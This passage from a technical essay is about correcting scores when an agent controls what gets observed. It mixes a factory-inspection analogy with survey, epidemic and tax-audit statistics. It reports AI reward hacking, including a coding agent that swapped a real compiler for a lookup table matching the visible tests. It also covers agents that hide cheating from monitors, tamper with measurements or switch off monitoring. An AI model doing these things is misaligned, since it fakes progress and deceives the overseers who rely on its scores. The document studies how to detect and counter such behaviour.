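
If θ is 10%, q is 25/100, or 25%, so detection has halved and the machines are as bad as before. If θ is 5%, q is still 50% (25/50), so the improvement is real. Chance typically moves the difference between a low and a high month by about 6 faults or less, so one month of each is usually enough to tell 50 from 25, as long as the machines' condition doesn't change between the two months.

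The coin toss matters because it has no connection to the state of the machines, unlike a hospital's decision about how much to scan.

False alarms make the estimates too high. If one in fifty inspections of a sound machine raises a false alarm, the owner gets 11.8% and 6.9% instead of 10% and 5%, but can still easily tell the two estimates apart. Careless inspectors are a bigger problem. If they miss half of the faults in the machines they check, a factory with 100 faulty machines produces the same counts as a carefully inspected factory with 50. The owner can find this out by sending a second inspector to some of the same machines, although both may miss the faults that are hardest to see.

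The method can also fail if the agent notices the variation. Suppose it learns when a high month is coming, patches up half of the faulty machines beforehand, and lets them fail again afterward. The inspectors then log about 37.5 faults in high months and 25 in low ones. The difference is only 12.5, which gives a θ of 2.5%, although the true figure never falls below 5%. To prevent this, the owner can toss the coin after the agent has finished its work for the month. The owner can also detect it by comparing breakdowns, which should be about equally common in high and low months if the agent isn't reacting.

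A better search can raise the count of flaws even when the flaws themselves haven't changed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI models search 49 programming tasks for solutions that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such solutions for 11 tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, and for 35 tasks across all three. The tasks were the same, so the whole difference came from detection. At least 35 tasks had the weakness, so Sonnet 4 had found at most 31% of them.

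### Withhold some of the tests

A developer can let a coding agent see some tests and keep others hidden. If the agent's program really improves, it should do better on both sets of tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent got a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. An average of 93 withheld tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group results, while a withheld test requires both in one query. The withheld tests added no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

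They define the gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of withheld tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size (the abstract gives 28), but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps, and giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably shrink them.

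One run shows how a score can improve while the program gets worse. An agent asked to build a compiler first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to prepared answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones, and the automatic search kept it because its visible score was higher.

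Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, but they call the whole gap between visible and withheld scores reward hacking. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that this mixes exploits with honest failure. The objection is right about the label, but the owner can still use the gap to judge whether the program improved. If the visible score rises and the withheld score doesn't, the rise is not evidence of a better program, whatever the agent was trying to do.

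The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, and Kezendirane offers a way to make it. In a simulated office task, an agent had to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its own list that it had marked complete, and it could remove orders from the list. In an example with six orders, an agent handles three correctly and still scores 100%. It might have made honest mistakes on the other three, marked them complete without doing the work, or deleted them from the list. Kezendirane undoes the suspicious step and recalculates the score, which stays at 100% if the mistakes were honest and drops to 50% in the other two cases. Deleting orders is a clear use of the detection channel, because the agent narrows what gets scored. The method only works for tricks that the researcher already knows to undo.

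Showing the agent more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25. Withheld tests also lose their value if developers use them to choose between versions, because developers then select the versions that do well on those particular tests.

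The withheld tests can also be wrong. Rajan had an AI model write new tests to block faulty solutions, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct fix. Such tests would show a gap even for a perfect program. Running each new test on a known correct solution before using it can catch this problem. Comparing programs with correct ones can also reveal errors that pass the tests. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding agent. On cases described in the task itself, 19.4% gave a different answer from the correct fix. Many of the differences were harmless, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong.

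### Compare two monitors

When a developer penalizes cheating that a training monitor detects, the monitor may flag the agent less often because the agent cheats less or because it hides its cheating better, as in Hochberg's payoff model. An independent monitor, one the developer doesn't use to train the agent or choose between versions, can help show which happened.

Let κ be the share of attempts with concealed cheating. The training monitor detects a concealed cheat with probability d, and the independent monitor does so with probability d′. Some share o of attempts involves open cheating, which both monitors detect with the same probability, a. If neither raises false alarms, the shares of attempts they flag are

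Training monitor: o × a + κ × d

Independent monitor: o × a + κ × d′

Subtracting the first from the second removes the open cheating and leaves

(d′ − d) × κ

If 5% of attempts contain concealed cheating (κ = 5%), then 1,000 attempts include 50 such cases. A training monitor that detects 10% of them (d = 0.1) flags 5, and an independent monitor that detects 60% (d′ = 0.6) flags 30. The difference between their flag rates is 2.5 percentage points. If the agent has really stopped cheating, κ is zero and so is the difference.

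The calculation depends on knowing both monitors' error rates. Suppose the agent never cheats, but the training monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of honest attempts and the independent monitor wrongly flags 3%. The difference is again 2.5 points. The monitors may also differ in how well they detect open cheating. Even if concealed cheating explains the whole difference, the developer needs d′ − d to calculate how common it is. If d′ − d is 0.25 instead of 0.5, a difference of 2.5 points means κ is 10%.

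To estimate these rates, the developer needs attempts whose status is known from other evidence. Staged cheating is the easiest to collect, but it may not resemble the cheating that training produces. Kezendirane cites a finding that monitors trained on cheating done at researchers' request often fail on cheating that arises in training. Running both monitors before the penalty begins also helps. If the difference between their results grows afterward, that is better evidence of concealment than a difference that was already there, which may come from false alarms.

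False alarms can account for most of the difference between two flag counts. Kezendirane gave the same small model two prompts and had it judge the same 60 attempts with each. With the first prompt, the model flagged 4 of the 14 attempts that involved exploits and no honest ones. With the second, it flagged 13 of the 14, but also 24 honest attempts. The second prompt produced 33 more flags than the first, 24 of them false alarms.

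Agreement between the monitors proves little, because they flag the same share of attempts whenever d′ equals d, however much the agent cheats. If both are 0.1 and the agent conceals cheating in 30% of attempts, each monitor flags 3%. The two values can be equal when tricks that fool one monitor also fool the other. Hochberg notes that models trained against one detector of their internal activity also evaded some detectors not used in training.

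Monitors can also miss the same exploit without any such training. In another test, Kezendirane scripted attempts in which the agent raised its score by adding extra orders to its list and completing them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had been better at separating exploits from honest failures, usually described this behavior correctly but flagged none of the 30 attempts, so two monitors like it would have agreed on every one. In a repeat with 25 attempts, the smaller model flagged all of them when it saw the full record, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A different kind of monitor can therefore help, but a correct flag doesn't show that the monitor understood the exploit.

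### Train a detector to spot tampering

The most ambitious check is a detector that classifies a good result as real or fake. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing such detectors. Each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted part of the data, the measurements are always right. In the rest, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome did not occur. The detector has to tell these fake successes from real ones without access to the true answers for the untrusted part.

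In one dataset, each example is a short program about a diamond in a vault. Some of the code may steal the diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and a printed list of its contents. In a fake success, the diamond is gone, but a hard rock has replaced it and other code has altered the shine reading and the list. The other datasets use stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, texts edited according to complicated rules, and programs with incomplete tests.

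One method trains a detector on failed tampering, such as when a thief fools two measurements but not the third. The disagreement between the measurements shows that something interfered, and the detector may learn to recognize tampering that fools all three. This method did better than simple baselines on the stories and the edited texts, but not as well as a detector trained on the true answers. On the programs with incomplete tests, which Roger and colleagues consider closest to a problem developers will soon face, the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. These experiments used small models that are now very old.

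In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual patterns inside models. The detectors did well on some tasks, but as with earlier detectors, none worked across all models and tasks.

A more recent benchmark, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), combines eleven public datasets of reward hacking. It does not include the 2023 datasets, so it can't be used to measure progress on them. Without special training, the best of six language models gave a hacked answer a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 96% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But on two datasets of long records from agents using tools, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the others. Those datasets differ in several ways, so the length of the records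 may not be the cause.

Training a detector helped unevenly. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of six datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. Training raised the model's average score on the same scale from 86% to 90%. Its score improved on five of the datasets but fell from 87% to 73% on the remaining one. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions was almost perfect on new ones but no better than guessing on free-form answers, probably because it had learned features of the format instead of signs of hacking.

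Even an accurate detector can hide a real improvement when cheating is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2.2% of honest attempts, the lowest false-alarm rate in the benchmark. If 1% of 10,000 attempts involve cheating, it flags about 308 attempts, only 90 of which involve cheating. If cheating then falls by half, the number of flags falls by only 14%, because most of the original flags were false alarms.

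### The six checks compared

| Check | What it separates | Cost | What the agent could learn to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count inspections | Fewer faults from fewer inspections | Low: a log the agent doesn't control | Keep up the number of inspections, but choose easy cases or look less carefully |
| Compare with unavoidable outcomes | A better factory from a shorter log | Low, but slow when the outcomes are rare | Prevent or hide only the failures that people notice |
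| Vary inspections at random | The true fault rate (θ) from the ascertainment probability (q) | Moderate: extra inspections and control of the schedule | Recognize months with more inspections and behave better in them |
| Withhold tests | A better program from one that only fits the visible tests | Moderate to high: a second set of tests, checked against correct solutions | Guess the withheld tests or find a copy |
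| Compare two monitors | Less cheating from better-hidden cheating | High: a second monitor and known error rates for both | Cheat in ways that both monitors miss |
| Train a tampering detector | Real successes from faked ones | High: suitable training data and fresh tests for each new setting | Tamper in ways unlike the training examples |

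## Correcting the score for how much was looked at

The factory owner may want to know how many machines are faulty, not just whether the number rose or fell. The log alone isn't enough to work this out, because its one number, M = Nθq, depends on two unknowns, the true fault rate θ and the ascertainment probability q. To correct for q, the owner needs either an estimate of it or a sample in which it is already known.

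### Random audits

In a *random audit*, the owner fully checks a number of machines picked by a draw that the agent can't influence. If a share p of the machines is faulty, the chance that n random checks all miss the faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the owner needs this to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault rate of 1% this gives 298.1, so the owner needs 299 checks. An owner who makes 299 checks and finds nothing can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The number of checks needed is about 3/p, where p is the fault rate, so a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks. In a factory of 1,000 machines, 258 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 faulty machines, because the owner never checks the same machine twice. If the auditors notice only half of the faults, the owner needs 598 checks instead of 299.

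Estimating a rate takes more work than finding one case. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true rate of 10%, 200 checks give a margin of 4.2 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 380 checks, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500. For large populations, these numbers hardly depend on population size. To get within 3 points, a company with a million machines therefore has to check only a tiny fraction of them, but the factory would have to check over a quarter of its machines.

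### Weighting each fault by its chance of being found

The owner can also use the agent's own inspections, if the owner knows how likely the agent was to inspect each machine. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each recorded fault by that probability. A fault on a machine with a one in ten chance of inspection counts as ten faults, because on average nine others like it went unseen.

Let Y be 1 for a faulty machine and 0 for a sound one, and let R be 1 if the agent inspects the machine and 0 if not. The estimate adds up R × Y / q over all machines. Since R equals 1 with probability q, its average is q, and

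average of Σ (R × Y / q) = Σ (q × Y / q) = Σ Y

The sum on the right is the true number of faults. The agent can change q, but this no longer changes the expected score.

The factory's 200 old machines have 60 faults, and its 800 newer ones have 40. The agent inspects 20 old machines and 480 newer ones, choosing at random within each group. On average it finds 6 + 24 = 30 faults, compared with 50 if it had spread its 500 inspections evenly. The weighted total averages 6/0.1 + 24/0.6 = 100, which is correct, but its typical error is about 20 faults, compared with 9 or 10 for evenly spread inspections.

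The method breaks down in three situations. One is when q is close to zero. If the agent inspects only 2 of the old machines, each fault it finds there counts as 100. It finds none about half of the time, so the estimate for the old machines is usually 0 or 100 and never close to 60. The estimate is still right on average, but an agent that earns a bonus for every month with a low score would benefit from the frequent zeros. If the agent inspects no old machines, there are no findings to weight, so the method can't correct the score.

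The owner may also have the wrong q. If the agent now inspects so carelessly that it misses half the faults, the weighted total falls to 50, which looks like an improvement to the owner.

The hardest case is when q depends on the fault itself. Suppose the agent can tell from the noise which of the newer machines are probably faulty, and avoids them. It inspects 12 of the 40 faulty ones and 468 of the 760 sound ones. The inspection rate is still 480 out of 800, or 60%, so the owner divides the 12 faults found by 0.6 and estimates 20 faults instead of 40.

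### Detectors that make mistakes

A count that includes false alarms needs another correction. If f is again the chance that a sound machine ends up in the log, the recorded share is m = θq + (1 − θ)f. Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (q − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of screening tests. The factory with false alarms recorded 59 faults when it inspected half its machines, so m is 0.059, q is 0.5 and f is 0.01. The formula gives 0.049/0.49, or 10%. When the agent halved its inspections, the number of recorded faults fell to 29.5, but q and f halved too, so the formula still gives 10%.

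Researchers now apply the same formula to AI models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If it approves half of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 33%. In practice, people have to estimate the judge's error rates by labeling some answers themselves. With 200 labeled answers, half of them correct, the paper's formula gives the 33% estimate a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

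People could instead estimate the accuracy directly from their labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat this simpler approach. On an easier benchmark, combining the judge with the labels gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone.

The correction also requires the judge to make errors at the same rate on the answers being scored as on the labeled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where it doesn't. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One AI judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates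 for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

The correction divides by q − f, which is small when the judge is poor, so it magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Training can cause such a mistake even if nobody changes the judge. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators rejected 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% afterward. Suppose they approve 90% of correct programs throughout, and half of the programs are correct both before and after training. Approvals then rise from 60% to 69%. An analyst who corrects both figures with the old error rates gets 50% and 65%, so the correction increases the false gain from 9 points to 15.

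### Why more biased data doesn't help

If random audits are expensive and the agent's log is long, it is tempting to rely on the log's size. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why this fails. For any n records from a population of N, however somebody obtained them,

sample average − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it was recorded. The formula follows from algebra alone and assumes only that the recorded values are correct. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average, and its typical size shrinks as the population grows. In other data it usually doesn't shrink, so the error depends on the share of the population the data cover, not on the number of records.

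Meng estimated from a large survey before the 2016 US election that the correlation ρ between supporting Donald Trump and being counted was about −0.005, meaning his supporters were slightly less likely to be counted. A poll of n people from a population of N is as accurate as a random sample of roughly n/(N − n) divided by ρ². With this ρ, a poll of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, is as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

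*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official COVID-19 vaccination records. One survey recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. In April its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Another survey used a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

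*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the designers of one of the criticized surveys, argues that no single number can determine whether a survey is suitable for every purpose, and that ρ is of little help in judging whether a survey can track trends. The point about trends is generally fair, because a constant bias cancels out. But this survey's errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so its estimated trend in vaccinations was wrong too.

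*Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts* (Dempsey, 2020) extends Meng's formula to tests that can give wrong results. Errors from who gets tested and errors from the test itself can add up, partly cancel, or reverse the direction of the bias. In late April 2020, Indiana carried out 95,879 tests in five days. If infected people were 1.5 times as likely as others to get tested, the resulting estimate was only as accurate as one from perfect tests on a random sample of 168 people. Even if the Indiana tests had been perfect, the formula gives only about 230, so most of the loss comes from who got tested.

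The number of tests makes almost no difference to this result. If Indiana had tested ten times as many people and the ratio had stayed at 1.5, the data would still have been worth about 168 random tests. Lowering the ratio to 1.2 would raise the figure to about 1,000. During the same five days, the state also contacted 15,495 randomly selected people and tested 3,658 of them. That sample may have been biased too, since most of the people contacted weren't tested. But the larger dataset would be as informative as a truly random sample of 3,658 people only if the ratio were very close to 1.

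### Calibrating a large biased source with a small random one

Biased data become much more useful once a random sample shows how biased they are. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) applies this to England. Every local area had plentiful test results, but they came mostly from health workers, contacts of known cases and people with symptoms. The REACT survey tested people chosen at random from the national patient register. It was reliable for regions but had only a few hundred to a couple of thousand participants in each local area.

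The model describes the bias by a single number, δ:

odds of a test if infected = e^δ × odds of a test if not infected

When δ is 3, the odds of getting a test are about 20 times higher for infected people. Since nearly everyone is uninfected, the chance that an uninfected person gets a test follows from the number of negative results. That chance and δ together give the chance that an infected person gets a test, and dividing the number of positive results by the chance for an infected person gives the number of infections.

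Suppose an area of 100,000 people has 1,800 negative tests and 200 positive ones in a week. An uninfected person's chance of being tested is about 1.8%. With δ at 3, an infected person's chance is about 27%, so about 200/0.27 = 740 people are infected, or 0.74% of the population. This is far below the 10% positivity rate but well above the 0.2% of people with a confirmed infection.

Nicholson and colleagues estimated δ for each of nine regions by comparing the ordinary tests with REACT, smoothed it over time, and applied it to every local area in that region. In three survey rounds between November 2020 and February 2021, the corrected local estimates differed from REACT's by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. They were also more precise than REACT's local figures.

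The small average error is partly to be expected, because the model had used the same survey's regional totals, and local estimates that fit a regional total tend to be right on average. The researchers ran a better test by leaving out the January 2021 round and inferring δ from the other rounds. The estimates became less precise, but the average error was still only 0.05 points. This worked because δ changed gradually, and nobody was trying to change it between surveys.

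### Estimating detection without a random sample

When there is no random sample but several people have looked for the same kind of problem, one option is the method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990), which models violations and their detection jointly. It uses factors that affect only detection, such as which inspector handled a case.

Suppose a roster assigns inspectors to machines without regard to the machines' condition. One inspector logs faults in 8% of machines and another in 4%. The machines are equally bad on average, so the second inspector must be missing at least half of the faults. This comparison gives only the ratio of the two inspectors' detection rates. To get the true fault rate, the analyst must also assume, for example, that the first inspector misses nothing or that detection follows a particular mathematical curve. If the first inspector misses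 half of the faults, the true rate is 16%, not 8%. The method also fails if the first inspector is given the machines more likely to be faulty.

*Capture–recapture*, which ecologists developed to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. If one inspector finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the first inspector found 20 of the 30 faults that the second found, or two-thirds. If the first inspector also found two-thirds of all faults, there are 40 / (2/3) = 60 in total.

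This requires the two searches to be independent, so that a fault one inspector misses is no harder for the other to find. Suppose that 50 of 100 faults are obvious and 50 are hidden, and that each inspector finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the hidden ones. Each inspector then finds about 45 faults, with 32 or 33 in common, so the estimate is about 62 faults instead of 100. An agent that hides its faults well makes this error worse, because the faults it hides from one inspector are likely to escape the other too.

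### Bounds when none of these assumptions hold

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit the data. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) does this for the first weeks of the pandemic. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. With no assumption about the other 99.5%, anywhere from none to all of them could have been infected, so the data barely narrowed the range of possible rates.

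Manski and Molinari then added an easily defended assumption that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested ones, since tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts. They also allowed for 10% to 40% of negative results being wrong. This narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. The ranges are still very wide, largely because up to 40% of the people who tested negative might have been infected, but they show how much any more exact estimate depends on its assumptions.

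For the factory, the opposite assumption may be reasonable. Suppose the agent chooses 500 machines to inspect and finds that 25 are faulty. The factory then has between 25 and 525 faulty machines. If the owner thinks the agent avoids faulty machines, the other 500 must include at least as many faulty ones, which raises the minimum to 50. The maximum stays at 525 until somebody inspects more machines.

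### Targeting audits without losing the estimate

Most of the effort in random audits goes to cases where nothing is wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has dealt with this by running two programs. One audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and the other collects unpaid tax by auditing returns that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one program could do both.

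They simulated it with the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014, with each method choosing 600 returns a year. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, first predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It then groups returns with similar predictions, picks groups at random with higher predictions more likely to be picked, and draws returns at random within a group. Because every return's chance of an audit is known, inverse-probability weighting gives an estimate for all taxpayers that is right on average.

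| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical scatter around that average | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, another setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
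| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits, and almost as much as auditing only the returns with the highest predictions. The differences in revenue between the first four methods are within the margin of error. But adaptive bin sampling gave less precise estimates, which were typically off by about 31%, or 25% with the other setting, when both kinds of error are combined (as the square root of the sum of their squares). The first method, which used a model to fill in the returns nobody audited, was off by only about 19%, and by about 10% with some random audits added.

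So the biased methods did better for a single estimate. Henderson and colleagues still reject them for this purpose, because US agencies are expected to produce unbiased figures and a model's bias isn't guaranteed to stay small. Averaging over many years also reduces scatter but may not remove bias. A budget larger than 600 audits a year would reduce the scatter and make adaptive bin sampling more attractive.

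The simulation used returns that taxpayers had already filed, so nobody could respond to the new audit rules.

### When the agent adapts to the correction

Many corrections use a q that somebody measured earlier. If the owner divides the log by last year's value, the corrected count is

M / q(old) = N × θ × q / q(old)

An agent that halves q this year still halves its corrected count, so the correction does not reduce the incentive to look less. The same applies to a judge's error rates measured before training, and to a δ carried forward from the last random survey. These methods work when the observation process does not respond to the correction, as with English COVID-19 testing, but are unsafe when the agent controls that process.

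Measuring q again each period solves much of this problem. Suppose the agent's log lists 25 faults this month. After the agent has finished, the owner audits 200 machines at random and finds 20 faults, 5 of which are in the log. The log therefore contains about a quarter of the faults, and the corrected total is 25/0.25 = 100. This is capture–recapture again, but a random draw now decides which machines the second search covers, so the agent can't make the two lists overlap more by choosing which machines to inspect. With only 5 faults in common, the estimate is rough. Here the audit alone, with 20 faults in 200 machines, gives the same answer more precisely.

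Inverse-probability weighting also still works if the owner sets the probabilities and keeps them well above zero. If taxpayers learn which kinds of return rarely get audited and start cheating on those, the weighted estimate gets noisier but stays right on average. A model trained on past audits would keep classifying such returns as honest until someone audited enough of them.

Scoring on a bound can also keep working after the agent adapts to it. An owner who scores the factory agent on the highest possible number of faults treats each uninspected machine as faulty, so skipping a machine can never improve the score. This is Milgrom's extreme skepticism again, and it is just as harsh on an agent that couldn't inspect everything. It also depends on honest inspections, since the agent could inspect every machine carelessly and report that all are sound.

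Even a random audit is reliable only if the auditor recognizes faults. Heyes (1994) points out that a regulated firm can lower the chance that an inspection leads to a penalty by "investing in uninspectability." The factory agent could do this by painting over cracks. If the auditors miss the painted cracks, the estimate will be too low, as it is with careless inspectors, and auditing more machines will only make the owner more confident in the wrong figure. The owner would need to check some of the audited machines more thoroughly, for example by taking them apart.

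## Training so that observation is no longer a lever

Random audits and similar methods correct a score after the agent has acted. A developer can also change the training so that the agent gains nothing by looking less or by interfering with what others see. Researchers have proposed putting observations out of the agent's reach, counting outcomes nobody saw, asking for feedback on actions the agent didn't take, and preventing the agent from influencing which goals it learns. A developer who uses a monitor can also keep its verdicts out of the reward.

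### Taking the decision away

The simplest change is to let the agent repair machines but not choose which ones get inspected. Everitt and colleagues analyze such changes with *causal influence diagrams*, which show each decision as a square, the agent's objective as a diamond and everything else as a circle. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

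In the factory, two chains of solid arrows connect the agent's decision to its score:

decision → condition of the machines → log → score

decision → number of inspections → log → score

The upper chain is the state channel and the lower one is the detection channel. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain from its decision to its score. When the owner sets the inspections, there is no longer an arrow from the agent's decision to the inspections, so the agent has no incentive to cancel them. A chain shows only that an incentive is possible, so the diagrams can rule out incentives but can't confirm them.

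An agent's advance knowledge of what will be measured and when matters too, even if the agent cannot control either. Local governments could not change the six-day schedule of the pollution monitors that Zou studied, but anyone could read it, and the air was cleaner on monitored days. If the owner chooses machines to inspect at random after the agent has finished the month's work, the agent can neither control nor know in advance which ones will be inspected. The owner then also knows each machine's chance of inspection and can therefore use inverse-probability weighting.

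Even when the draw is hidden, a third chain remains, because the agent can make faults harder to see, for example by painting over cracks. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the inputs to the reward function, the rule that turns observations into a reward. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another, an agent earns a reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. It gets the highest reward by sticking pictures of diamonds on the lens until they fill the camera's view, then going to the goal area.

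Sticking pictures on the lens makes it harder for the agent to find its way if it navigates by the same camera. This drawback disappears when the agent and the reward function use separate observations. The maintenance agent doesn't need the owner's log to run the factory, so it loses nothing by making the log less accurate.

One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues discuss is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. In the diamond example, the developer could reward the agent only for taking one step up, then the correct number of steps to the right, and then stopping. This works, but a developer who already knows the correct sequence of actions could program it directly.

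The other remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds still has reason to keep track of the real ones, because it needs to predict what it will see if it removes the pictures. Under this reward, looking less brings no gain on average. Suppose the agent thinks a machine has a 20% chance of being faulty and loses one point per expected fault. If it doesn't inspect the machine, it loses 0.2 points. If it inspects, it has a 20% chance of losing one point and an 80% chance of losing nothing, which also averages 0.2.

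For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations have to show, at least sometimes, whether the task is complete. The agent must also not gain by changing how it forms beliefs. Everitt and colleagues address this last requirement by having the agent judge every plan with its current model of the world, as if that model would never change.

Everitt and colleagues leave building and testing practical versions of such a system to future work. They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. Experiments by Zhong and colleagues already showed this limit when coding agents with read-only tests found other ways to cheat.

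### Counting outcomes that nobody saw

When an agent can't avoid influencing observation to some degree, the developer can change how training treats a missing reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning for this purpose. In this version, every action earns a reward, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor might be a sensor or a homeowner who is sometimes out. The agent aims to maximize the total of all rewards, including those it never sees.

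Suppose the maintenance agent can either repair a machine with inspections on or turn inspections off and skip the repair. Repairing earns −3 because of the parts and labor, and the agent sees this reward. Skipping earns −10, but the agent sees no reward. If training treats a missing reward as zero, skipping looks better than repairing. If the agent has previously skipped repairs with inspections on, it can instead estimate the missing reward as −10, and repairing looks better.

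Parisi and colleagues prove that a method of this kind eventually finds the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must always be able to return to every situation. It must be able to see the reward for every action in every situation at least some of the time. And the monitor must be *truthful*, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing.

The method deals with missing records but not with false ones, and even a harmless-looking distortion can break the truthfulness condition. For example, developers often clip rewards to between −1 and 1 to make training more stable. A monitor that did this would show −1 for both repairing and skipping, so the agent could not tell which was worse.

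Parisi and colleagues compared five learning methods on a grid of nine cells. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 10 for entering certain cells, and lost 0.2 for each step with monitoring on. An agent that treated missing rewards as zero walked across the penalty cells with monitoring off, then turned it on to collect the reward at the goal. An agent that learned only from visible rewards asked for monitoring all the time. When this second agent had to press a button to turn monitoring on, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off, because it had learned nothing about those situations.

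Two other methods kept separate estimates for the task and for the cost of monitoring. They solved the easier versions but failed when the agent had to use the button. Only the method that filled in missing rewards with learned estimates found the best policy in all three versions. An agent that always saw its rewards learned faster than this method, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

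### Rewards that the agent can never see

Some rewards may never be visible, for example because no sensor covers part of a building. The agent can't learn the best policy in that case, because it can't tell a good outcome there from a bad one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never see. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which, so it takes the gold even if the treasure is there.

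This resembles Milgrom's extreme skepticism, except that the agent applies it to its own unseen rewards. Assuming the worst removes the benefit of staying out of sight, but an agent that did so from the start would avoid unfamiliar actions and never find out which rewards it could see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between episodes in which it seeks out rewards it hasn't yet seen and episodes in which it maximizes its total reward while assuming the lowest possible value for anything still unseen.

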